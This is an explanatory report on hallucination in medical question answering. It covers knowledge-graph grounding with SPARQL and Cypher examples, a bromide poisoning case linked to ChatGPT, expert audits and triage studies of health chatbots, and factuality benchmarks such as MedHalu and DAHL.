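# Hallucination in Medical Question Answering and Grounding in Biomedical Knowledge Graphs

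## Medical hallucination, knowledge graphs and how one is used to ground an answer

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the model's evidence. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They generate text from patterns learned in training and on their own do not look up facts, so a wrong dose can appear in the same confident prose as a right one. Patients, clinicians and the general public ask these systems health questions, and some act on the answers.

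One proposed remedy is grounding, which means tying an answer to outside evidence. Software can give the model the evidence before it answers, or check the answer against the evidence afterwards. The evidence may be ordinary text, such as guidelines and journal abstracts, or a knowledge graph, which stores facts as typed relations ("treats", "causes") between named things such as drugs and diseases. Wikidata is a free, general-purpose graph edited by volunteers and hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation. PrimeKG covers only biomedicine and connects diseases with drugs, genes and other entities. Developers also build graphs by using software to extract facts from papers in PubMed, a biomedical database run by the US National Library of Medicine.

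### Four kinds of error

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a medical hallucination. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a response that looks convincing but is factually incorrect. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review by Basu and Huynh (2026), also includes output that is unfaithful to the material given to the model. A true statement can be unfaithful because the material doesn't support it, and a faithful statement can be false because the material is out of date or wrong.

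A medical hallucination can be a false statement of fact, as in Basu and Huynh's example of a model stating that aspirin is contraindicated (medically inadvisable) in myocardial infarction. Aspirin is in fact a standard early treatment for a heart attack. Sometimes only a number is wrong. Farrow and colleagues give the example of advice to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache, where the drug is suitable but the dose is too high.

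The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes unsupported claims as diagnostic, prognostic or treatment statements that go further than the available evidence. For example, a model might read a record of pneumonia and add a possible chronic lung disease, with no test to suggest it. *CuraView* (2026), which presents a system for checking clinical documents against a patient's records, separates claims that conflict with an entry in the record from claims that the record neither confirms nor contradicts, such as an appendectomy that never took place. Software can only flag the second kind as suspicious. Knowledge graphs present the same difficulty, because a fact missing from the graph may be false or may be true but unrecorded.

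Computer scientists often use another pair of terms to classify hallucinations. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose (2026), in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, call a hallucination intrinsic when it contradicts the model's input, and extrinsic when only an outside source can confirm or refute it.

An invented source is a study, statistic or guideline that does not exist. The LingSante taxonomy groups it with misattribution, where the source is real but does not contain the claim. The medical statement beside the citation may be correct, but the reader cannot use the reference to check it, which is the first place a careful clinician would look.

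A dangerous omission leaves out a step, an instruction or a safeguard, and it can harm a patient as much as a false statement can. An answer that recommends isotretinoin for severe acne without mentioning pregnancy may contain no false sentence, yet the drug causes birth defects. Farrow and colleagues list omission as a type of hallucination, but an omission states nothing, so it falls outside the definition at the start of this section. It deserves separate treatment because a method that only checks each sentence of an answer can't detect what the answer leaves out.

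### Triples, paths and endpoints

A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (zinc gluconate, contraindication, multiple sclerosis). The subject and object are nodes, and the relation is an edge between them. In the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a data format for the web, a graph is a set of triples. The World Wide Web Consortium's draft standard *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) treats an asserted triple as a claim that the relation holds, so a triple can be wrong.

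The format has a second limit that matters in medicine. A triple relates two things, and RDF can express a relation among more than two only indirectly. A triple can hold "avoid this drug in this disease", but if the warning applies only by mouth and above a certain dose, whoever builds the graph must either spread the statement over several linked triples or drop the conditions. In *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Question Answering* (Pusch and Conrad, 2024), an answer key drawn from part of PrimeKG lists hydrocortisone among the drugs contraindicated in dermatitis, even though hydrocortisone cream is a common treatment for it. The edge has most likely lost a condition, perhaps the form of the drug or the type of dermatitis.

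Triples that share a node can form a path. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, write a path as (e₁, r₁, e₂, r₂, …, rₖ₋₁, eₖ), where each e is an entity, each r is a relation, and every step from one entity to the next is a triple in the graph. The length of the path is k − 1, the number of relations, or hops. Answering "Which drugs are contraindicated in multiple sclerosis?" takes one hop. Finding the side effects of drugs indicated for Richter syndrome, a rare and aggressive lymphoma, takes two hops, one from the disease to a drug and another from the drug to its side effects. Longer paths reach more facts but provide weaker evidence. For example, if a drug treats one disease, and that disease shares a gene with another, the drug does not necessarily treat the second disease.

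A program queries a knowledge graph through an endpoint, which W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Protocol* (2026) defines as the web address at which a query service listens for requests. Endpoints change over time. On 20 January 2026, for example, engineers switched off the legacy endpoint that had served the full Wikidata graph, according to their log on Wikimedia Phabricator. Items describing scholarly articles, which made up about a third of Wikidata according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, are now in a separate graph. A program that needs data on both a drug and the papers about it therefore has to query two graphs instead of one.

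Two query languages dominate the work on grounding. SPARQL is the language for RDF graphs. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026) builds its queries from triple patterns, which are triples with a variable in one or more positions; the service returns every value that makes the pattern match the data. The following query asks Wikidata for diseases and the drugs that treat them:

```
SELECT ?disease ?drug
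WHERE { ?disease wdt:P2176 ?drug . }
```

The words with question marks are variables. P2176 is Wikidata's identifier for the relation between a disease and a drug used to treat it. BiGCaT's *Assignment 2*, a bioinformatics teaching exercise, uses it in the same way. According to State Library Victoria's guide to Wikidata (2025), the prefix "wdt:" selects values that editors have marked as preferred, and selects ordinary values only when there are no preferred ones. If an editor marks one treatment as preferred, the query leaves out the others.

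Cypher is the usual query language for property graphs, whose nodes and edges have attributes such as a name. The database company Neo4j developed Cypher, and the language's open specification, openCypher, is moving towards the international standard GQL. Simple queries already work in both Cypher and GQL, according to Neo4j's *GQL conformance* (2026).

### One question through the pipeline

Pusch and Conrad use the question of which drugs a patient with multiple sclerosis should avoid as their worked example, on a subset of PrimeKG that extends two hops from the disease. Their answer key lists two drugs, ascorbic acid (vitamin C) and zinc gluconate. The graph does contain edges linking both to the disease, but the key only records what is in the graph and is not clinical advice. The model's answers and the variations on the question below are illustrative.

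The software first has to find the entities and the relation in the question, here the disease "multiple sclerosis" and the relation contraindication. The error at this step is a missed mention. If the patient adds that she is pregnant and the software picks out only the multiple sclerosis, the answer can have a dangerous omission even if every later step works perfectly.

The next step is entity linking, which matches each mention to a node. A difference in spelling can be enough to prevent a match. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "haemoptysis" (coughing up blood), which a graph may store as "Hemoptysis". They address this with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links synonyms from more than 200 medical vocabularies under shared identifiers. Pusch and Conrad's system relies heavily on exact string matches, so a patient who typed "MS" might get nothing back. A wrong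 match is worse than no match, because it retrieves facts about something else. "MS" also abbreviates mitral stenosis, a heart-valve disease, and a link to that node would return facts that may be true but are irrelevant to the patient.

Then the system fetches triples. In Pusch and Conrad's design the language model writes the query itself, and they show how a typical attempt goes wrong:

```
MATCH (d:pathway {name:"multiple sclerosis"})
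      -[:contraindication]->(dr:drug)
RETURN dr;
```

The query labels multiple sclerosis as a biological pathway when it is a disease. The arrow runs from disease to drug, whereas in this graph contraindication edges run from drug to disease. (Pusch and Conrad had made nearly all relations one-directional to speed up queries, so the direction matters more than it otherwise would.) The last line also returns the whole drug record when the user wanted a name. A checking program corrects all of this before the query runs:

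```
MATCH (d:disease {name:"multiple sclerosis"})
      <-[:contraindication]-(dr:drug)
RETURN dr.name;
```

The extra data in the drug record is a minor problem, but the wrong label and the reversed arrow are more serious because either can make a valid query return an empty list. An empty list looks the same whether the query was faulty, the graph is incomplete or no such drug exists. If a technical fault produces the empty list and the system interprets it as "no drugs to avoid", the system makes a false medical claim. The graph can also introduce errors when it holds an edge that is wrong, outdated or missing the conditions under which it applies.

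The fetched facts now go into the model's prompt. In *MultiHal*, a dataset that pairs questions with Wikidata paths, Lavrinovics, Hose and colleagues (2025) put the path before the question, which is about the simplest format possible. They value triples partly because triples use fewer words than passages of text. The facts can still make a long list, however. Pusch and Conrad's key for the Richter syndrome question includes dozens of side effects, from nausea to cardiac arrest. The model may overlook the item that matters if the software passes on the whole list, but shortening the list may remove that item.

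The model then writes the answer. A faithful answer would state that the graph lists ascorbic acid and zinc gluconate as contraindicated. A model might instead add the unsupported claim that ascorbic acid damages nerve tissue, a reason that appears nowhere in the triples. Or it might tell the patient that all other drugs are safe, which treats a short list as complete. Dolci and colleagues identify this stage as a lasting weakness of retrieval, since a model can still hallucinate when it summarises and rewrites what the software fetched.

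As a last step, software can check the answer by splitting it into atomic claims (single statements that can each be true or false), linking their entities to nodes again, and looking for evidence in the graph. The system that Zhou and colleagues built labels a claim "unverifiable" if it contains an entity that matches no node, and leaves that claim out of the score. This is cautious, but a high score then covers only the claims that could be checked against the graph. Distance in the graph can also be misleading, because "indication" and "contraindication" both join a drug to a disease in one hop. A checker that looked only at path length would therefore approve both a claim and its opposite. A checker also cannot catch an error in the graph by consulting the same graph that supplied the facts.

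### Where the graph can act

Developers do not always use the whole pipeline, and the graph can enter it at different points. One option is to use the graph as retrieved context, a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software collects triples around the linked nodes and adds them to the prompt, and the model combines them with what it learned in training. This method can handle loosely worded questions, but the model may ignore or misread the triples.

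A graph can also act as a database, as in Pusch and Conrad's system. The model translates the question into a query, the graph returns a list, and a model turns the list into a sentence. The facts in the answer should come from the graph alone, and a user can inspect the query that produced them. However, this only works for questions the graph can answer, and a small error in the query changes the result.

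A knowledge graph can be used to check an answer after the model has written it. This works even with a commercial model whose inner workings are closed, and it leaves the model free to write about matters outside the graph. Dolci and colleagues give the example of a question about the uses of a microwave oven. An unaided model lists reheating food, cooking and charging electronic devices. With retrieval, the model lists only reheating food, which is true but incomplete. Checking the answer afterward lets the model give a fuller one, but some claims can be neither confirmed nor refuted by the graph. In a medical setting, the software must choose whether to show such a claim, mark it as unverified or remove it, and removing a true warning creates an omission.

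## Harm cases and audits of health chatbots in public use

### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old man who poisoned himself with bromide after consulting ChatGPT about his diet. He had no psychiatric history and came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that weren't there. He tried to escape, and the hospital held him under an involuntary psychiatric order.

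The man's chloride reading was well above normal but his sodium was not, so his doctors suspected a false reading. The common laboratory test for chloride also picks up bromide at high levels. A dedicated test later measured 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the reference range. As he improved, the man explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought online. He spent three weeks in hospital, where he received intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic, and he was stable without medication two weeks after he left.

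Doctors knew bromide poisoning well in the early twentieth century, when bromide salts were common in over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety. It may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions at the time. The danger of eating bromide was in the medical literature long before ChatGPT existed.

What ChatGPT told the man is much less certain, because Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the conversation. They could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, though they think this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

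The case may not involve a hallucination. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning products, so an answer saying this would be true but dangerous to someone preparing food. If the chatbot gave such an answer, its fault was omitting a warning against eating bromide, which a sentence-by-sentence check would probably have missed. The man also contributed substantially to the outcome. He had studied nutrition at college, designed his own experiment and kept to an extremely restrictive diet that had left him short of several vitamins.

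In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. In October 2026 Sam Illingworth, who writes the newsletter *Slow AI*, asked four chatbots the man's question about cutting salt from his diet, along with the five health questions that people most often ask AI. None repeated the bromide error. Illingworth wrote in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* that the answers were good but had omissions that readers would not notice.

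That is encouraging about bromide, but it is weaker evidence about unusual questions in general. Nobody can repeat the man's exact words without the original conversation. His story had also been in the news for more than a year, so a chatbot may have avoided the mistake because accounts of it were in its training data or search results.

### From one patient to a rate

A case report can show that a chatbot's answer may contribute to serious harm, but not how often this happens. This man's case was published because he fell ill, and no one writes case reports about people who asked about salt and got a sensible answer.

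Calculating a rate of harm requires the number of people who ask chatbots about their health and the number who come to harm. Researchers have a rough idea of the first. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot for health information at least once a month, which would be more than 40 million people. The surveys predate the paper's publication in February 2026, so the number may well be higher now.

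The number of people harmed is much harder to find. In the bromide case, the link to ChatGPT became known only because the patient recovered enough to explain it. A patient who delays going to hospital on a chatbot's advice may never mention the chatbot, and a doctor may never ask.

### Expert audits of chatbot answers

In an audit, researchers write a set of questions, collect the chatbots' answers and ask experts to grade them. This gives a rate of bad answers, but an audit seldom shows harm because no patient acts on the advice.

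*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, a 2026 paper in BMJ Open, found that half of all chatbot answers were problematic. In February 2025 the researchers asked each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject graded the answers, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

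The researchers called an answer "problematic" if it could plausibly steer a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance towards an ineffective treatment or harm. They also looked for false balance, where a chatbot presents scientific and unscientific claims as if they had equal support. "Problematic" therefore covers more than hallucination, because an answer can show false balance without containing a false sentence.

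The researchers also wrote the questions to push the models towards misinformation, which may have overstated the problem, according to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. The one-in-five figure comes from testing early-2025 chatbots with deliberately difficult questions in subjects where misinformation is common, so it is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary question gets a dangerous answer today.

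BMJ Group states in its release that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That would leave only about 20 such answers for the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that overall quality did not differ significantly between the five. The 29 probably includes Grok's somewhat problematic answers too.

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Gardner and colleagues, 2025), a physician-led study, tested Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 on 222 requests for primary care advice that resembled what patients ask, and evaluated all 888 answers. According to a summary in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from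 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. For Claude and Llama, the problematic share was three to four times the unsafe share, so the same chatbot can look much worse depending on which measure is reported.

Several audits from 2026 each test newer models on a single condition or subject. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* examined 300 answers about painful nerve damage from diabetes. Its graders classed 28 of them (9.3%) as unsafe or potentially unsafe, and six of those as major. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* found no harmful advice in 100 answers from five chatbots, although Kimi and Gemini more often left out key information.

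Results on diet were less reassuring. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* examined 290 answers about vegetarian and vegan eating and found potentially harmful content from all five chatbots tested. Advice about supplements can matter a great deal to someone who is pregnant or ill, even though people tend to think of diet as a low-risk subject. Nutrition also had the worst results of the five subjects in the BMJ Open audit, and the bromide case involved diet too.

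Together, these studies can't reliably show a trend because they address different questions and define harm differently. Some are also very small. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury and found inaccurate or misleading statements in eight. None of the eight came from ChatGPT 5.5, but it supplied only 11 answers, and a chatbot that errs in a fifth of its answers would still have about a one in 12 chance of giving 11 without a mistake.

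Some newer models still invent references. In the BMJ Open audit, no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. In the rosacea study, the share of supplied references that were fabricated ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which reduced the opportunity for fabrication but also left readers with fewer sources to check.

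### Missed emergencies

An answer can get every medical fact right and still send the patient to the wrong place. Such a mistake can do the most harm in triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. A blinded study of respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. Among 50 responses per chatbot to high-risk questions, it found major safety errors in four from ChatGPT (8%), seven from Gemini (14%) and 11 from Grok (22%). The differences between the chatbots could be due to chance.

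The most disputed result concerns ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the service on 60 descriptions of patients, varying details such as race, sex and whether a relative had played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each patient. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

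Those 64 responses covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health never underrated the urgency. The 52% failure rate therefore doesn't apply to emergencies in general.

In its explanations for the asthma answers, ChatGPT Health described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A knowledge graph could have confirmed the link between raised carbon dioxide and failing breathing, but ChatGPT Health had already made that link and erred by giving the sign too little weight.

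Extra facts sometimes seemed to make responses worse. When Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. When they added normal laboratory results to the description, the banner appeared in none.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the test resembled an exam, not a patient's conversation. Its prompts required one of four letters as the answer, limited the model to the information in the message and ruled out clarifying questions. They reran the asthma case on five other models, 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in four of 25 attempts when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3 Flash rose from six correct answers to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from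 none to 25. The two Claude models were correct every time in both formats.

This is good evidence that the letter format can itself cause a model to fail. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so their results don't show that the format caused its failures. The format also doesn't explain every error. Across 17 scenarios, the five models reached the correct level of urgency 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% of the time with messages written as a patient might write them, so about 30% of the answers to the patient-style messages were still wrong. Every model recognised diabetic ketoacidosis in the team's own scenarios, but Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in only nine of 16 responses when the team used the original prompts. Patients don't write with a triage scale in mind, and the way their situation is worded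 clearly affects the advice they get.

### Vaccines, outbreaks and search summaries

Public-health answers deserve separate attention because one error can reach many people. A doctor's mistake about a vaccine affects that doctor's patients, whereas a chatbot may repeat the same mistake to anyone who asks. People who then refuse the vaccine can pass the disease to others who never used the chatbot.

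Chatbots did fairly well on vaccines, their best of the five subjects in the BMJ Open audit, with a mean z-score of −2.57 in CIDRAP's account, against +4.35 for nutrition. A z-score measures how far a result departs from what chance would produce, and here a negative value means fewer problematic answers than expected. The test was reasonably demanding because its questions were written to draw out misinformation. One likely reason for the difference is that health agencies have published a lot of clear material on vaccines, while much online writing about diet and athletic performance comes from people selling something.

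That result should not be extended to outbreaks. The science behind a long-established vaccine changes slowly, but case counts, affected areas and official advice can all change within a week. A chatbot that relies only on its training data will miss such changes. One that can search the web may find newer advice if it searches and picks the right page.

AI summaries in search engines further increase the potential for harm because they reach people who did not choose to consult a chatbot. The BMJ Open audit tested chatbots rather than search summaries and had no category for outbreaks, so its good results for vaccines do not show that search summaries or answers about outbreaks are accurate.

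### When lay people hold the conversation

Audits leave out the person asking the question, whereas Bean and colleagues studied 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in a randomised trial between August and October 2024. Each participant read about a patient with everyday symptoms, then named the conditions that might explain them and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service site.

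When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot groups. The chatbot groups and the control group did about equally well at choosing what action to take, but most people in every group chose wrongly.

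Much of the loss occurred during the conversations between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that the participant's first message left out important information in 16 of them. Participants added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, so many participants saw a correct suggestion and did not use it. Correct suggestions were hard to pick out because the models offered about two possible conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and gave people little help in choosing between them.

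Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, as saying that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". That is a fair summary of the models' ability to name conditions, but it overstates their ability to choose the right action, which they did only 56.3% of the time even when given the full scenario. Their advice could also be inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

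The results for Command R+ suggest that grounding may not solve the problem. Bean and colleagues included it because it searches the internet before answering, yet its users named no more relevant conditions than users of the other two models. Retrieval can supply facts about a symptom only if the patient mentions it. But the trial didn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the three models differed in many other ways.

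The trial tested models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Better scores on medical exams would not be enough to show that newer models help the public more, though. The models in the trial sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the corresponding scenario right. Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did.

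Users also can't be relied on to notice a weak answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in a patient's style. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay raters gave all three chatbots similarly favourable marks. The physicians flagged outright hallucinations in fewer than 1% of cases for each chatbot. With so few raters, the difference between the two groups is only suggestive, but it fits the trial, in which people had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones.

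*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 adults in the United States through Google's health app. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions against two versions of an agent that led people step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged the structured conversations more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's circumstances, and participants who had them more often said they felt prepared. Medical safety was similarly high in all three groups. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether people would have prepared just as well without one.

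## Benchmarks and expert grading of medical hallucination

Expert audits are too slow to repeat in full for every new model, so researchers also build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. Medical benchmarks differ so much in what they measure that the same model can look nearly faultless on one and mediocre on another.

### Exam questions

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the best next step. A program grades the answers by comparing the chosen letter with the answer key, so no expert has to grade them.

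Recent models do very well on MedQA. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 500 of the questions, and it answered 90.0% correctly. A study in *Nature Medicine* had reported 94.2% for the same model, and they attribute the gap to changes in the model during the four months between the two tests. In a smaller run, GPT-4.1 scored 89.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 92.7%. That difference is within the margin of error, so MedQA is no longer very useful for ranking strong models.

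A multiple-choice exam is a poor test for hallucination because it can't reveal an invented reference or an unsupported remark about dosage, which the model never has to write. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) says that hallucinations occur only in free responses. That is a little too strong, since a model that picks a wrong option has endorsed a false statement.

### True or false statements from UMLS

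In *Fact or Guesswork?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recall simple medical facts, without the reasoning that exam questions require. They turned UMLS triples into statements for the model to judge true or false. For every true statement, they made three false ones by replacing the object with another of the same type, which gave 3,000 items in all. GPT-4o mini judged true the false statement that a certain multivitamin tablet contains Lipitor, a cholesterol drug.

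The models in this test are now old. OpenAI's GPT models averaged 69% on the true statements and 88% on the false ones, or 83% overall. The overall figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "false" would score 75%. The Llama 3 models averaged 68%, worse than that program. Across the models, accuracy was 93% for clinical drugs but was lowest, at 41%, for signs and symptoms, a category that includes rare terms such as swallow syncope (fainting brought on by swallowing).

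Li and colleagues then used software to fetch relevant facts and add them to the prompt. GPT-4o's score rose by almost 12 points to 96.5%. However, the facts came from the same collection of triples that had supplied the questions, which also contained the answers, so the result mostly shows that GPT-4o can use a fact given in its prompt. Not every model could do this, and the score of the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, fell to 34.5% because it began to accept nearly every statement, true or false.

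Some answers in the key are also disputable. One item marked true gives the gastrointestinal tract as the primary site of a tumour of the bile duct outside the liver. GPT-4o mini rejected it, and an anatomist might too, because anatomists normally assign the bile ducts to the biliary system. Li and colleagues checked the false items only against the triples they had collected, so a statement marked false could be a true one missing from that collection.

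### Answers with planted errors

Another approach is to plant errors in answers and test who notices them. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues collected 2,077 health questions and had GPT-3.5 write plausible but flawed answers to about three-quarters of them. One flawed answer blames pneumonia on cold air and dairy products. Thirty people with a medical education and 30 laypeople then judged 500 of the answers, with three raters from each group for every answer.

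About 74% of the answers contained an error, so a rater who flagged every answer would have been correct that often. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which averages separate scores for flawed and sound answers. It runs from 0 to 1, and flagging every answer would score about 0.43.

| Source of the questions | Experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA (articles on a health website) | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
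| LiveQA (questions sent to the US National Library of Medicine) | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| MedicationQA (consumer questions about drugs) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Overall, the experts scored 0.70, the laypeople 0.57 and GPT-4 0.56. The gap between experts and laypeople is consistent with the smaller study, in which lay raters gave three chatbots similar marks while physicians saw clear differences. Even the experts struggled with LiveQA, whose questions are far longer than the others and often include personal details. GPT-4's result is dated, and a model from late 2026 may not do as badly.

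The experts said they had used their own knowledge and websites such as the National Health Service's. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4 the experts' reasoning along with each answer, its score rose by five to seven points, depending on the source of the questions. That is a modest gain, given that an expert's reasons for calling an answer wrong nearly reveal the verdict.

MedHalu can't show how often models hallucinate, because GPT-3.5 produced the benchmark's errors on request. Errors that a model makes by accident may be harder or easier to spot. The benchmark also uses "hallucination" broadly. One "hallucinated" answer, to a question about what hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken eardrum, warns only that hydrogen peroxide can cause damage, which is unhelpful but not false.

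As evidence that the labels are sound, Agarwal and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83 between the experts and the labels. But the experts' accuracy against the labels ranged from only 59% to 81%, and kappa can't be higher than the raw rate of agreement, so the two figures must describe different things. If GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to insert the error it was asked for, some of the experts' apparent mistakes were correct judgments.

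### Long answers split into claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer loses a lot of information. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) instead checks each claim separately. It contains 8,573 questions that GPT-4 wrote from 2,519 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical articles. The model under test answers in its own words. GPT-4o splits the answer into atomic claims, and another model with access to web search labels each claim true or false. An answer's score is the fraction of its claims labeled true, and the DAHL score is the average over all answers.

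GPT-4o scored 0.9365, and the best open model, the largest Qwen-2, scored 0.8997. The comparison is not quite fair to the open models, because Seo and colleagues tested them before any training to follow instructions. Even at a score of 0.94, an answer with ten claims would contain at least one false claim about half the time if errors were independent.

To check the method, two people scored 99 answers by hand, and their scores correlated with the automatic ones at 0.55. That correlation is high enough to compare models over thousands of answers, but too low to trust the score of any one answer.

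DAHL excludes replies such as "I don't know", so a model gets no credit for them. It also doesn't penalize answers that fail to address the question. One model was asked how common cystic lymphangioma (a malformation of the lymph vessels) is in newborns and where it occurs. It described a review of birth records at a single hospital but gave neither the rate nor the location. The answer would still have scored well if a web search had confirmed the details of that review.

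Huang and colleagues tested how much such scores depend on the method. They took 300 doctors' replies to patients on Reddit and had Llama 3.1 reword them in the style of a chatbot, without changing the medical advice. They scored these replies using three methods of splitting text into claims: FActScore (designed for biographies), VeriScore, and their own MedScore. Three models judged each set of claims, one of them using two different reference texts.

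| Judge and reference | FActScore claims | MedScore claims | VeriScore claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from its own knowledge | 32% | 70% | 82% |
| OpenBioLLM, from its own knowledge | 84% | 95% | 94% |
| Mistral Small 3, with the doctor's original reply | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| Mistral Small 3, with passages from medical literature | 45% | 63% | 65% |

The measured factuality of the same replies therefore ranged from 32% to 95%. Part of this spread comes from how each method splits replies into claims. FActScore produced 28.6 claims per reply on average, MedScore 13.6 and VeriScore 3.9. Many of FActScore's claims were faulty. For example, it extracted the claim that the tests are rare from a sentence saying that a doctor might suggest a specialist *if* the tests were rare. VeriScore extracted too few claims. It found nothing to check in 44 of the 300 replies, and its average excluded them.

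The choice of judge affects the score just as much. Given the same FActScore claims, GPT-4o accepted 32% and OpenBioLLM, a model specially trained on medicine, accepted 84%. Huang and colleagues found that OpenBioLLM's score was higher because it judged less carefully and tended to accept malformed claims.

Changing only the reference text lowered the score for MedScore's claims from 93% to 63%. One reply stated that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks off physically demanding work after removal of a wrist ganglion, a type of cyst. The search retrieved papers on related operations that gave no such recommendation, and the judge marked the claim false, although it was only unsupported by the retrieved passages. Checkers such as FAITH and MedRAGChecker, which look for evidence in a knowledge graph, have the same problem when the graph lacks the relevant facts.

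Huang and colleagues advise against relying on any single factuality score, which seems right. A hallucination rate for a medical chatbot means little unless it is reported with the splitting method, reference and judge used to produce it. They also acknowledge that none of these scores can detect omissions.

### Physician-written rubrics

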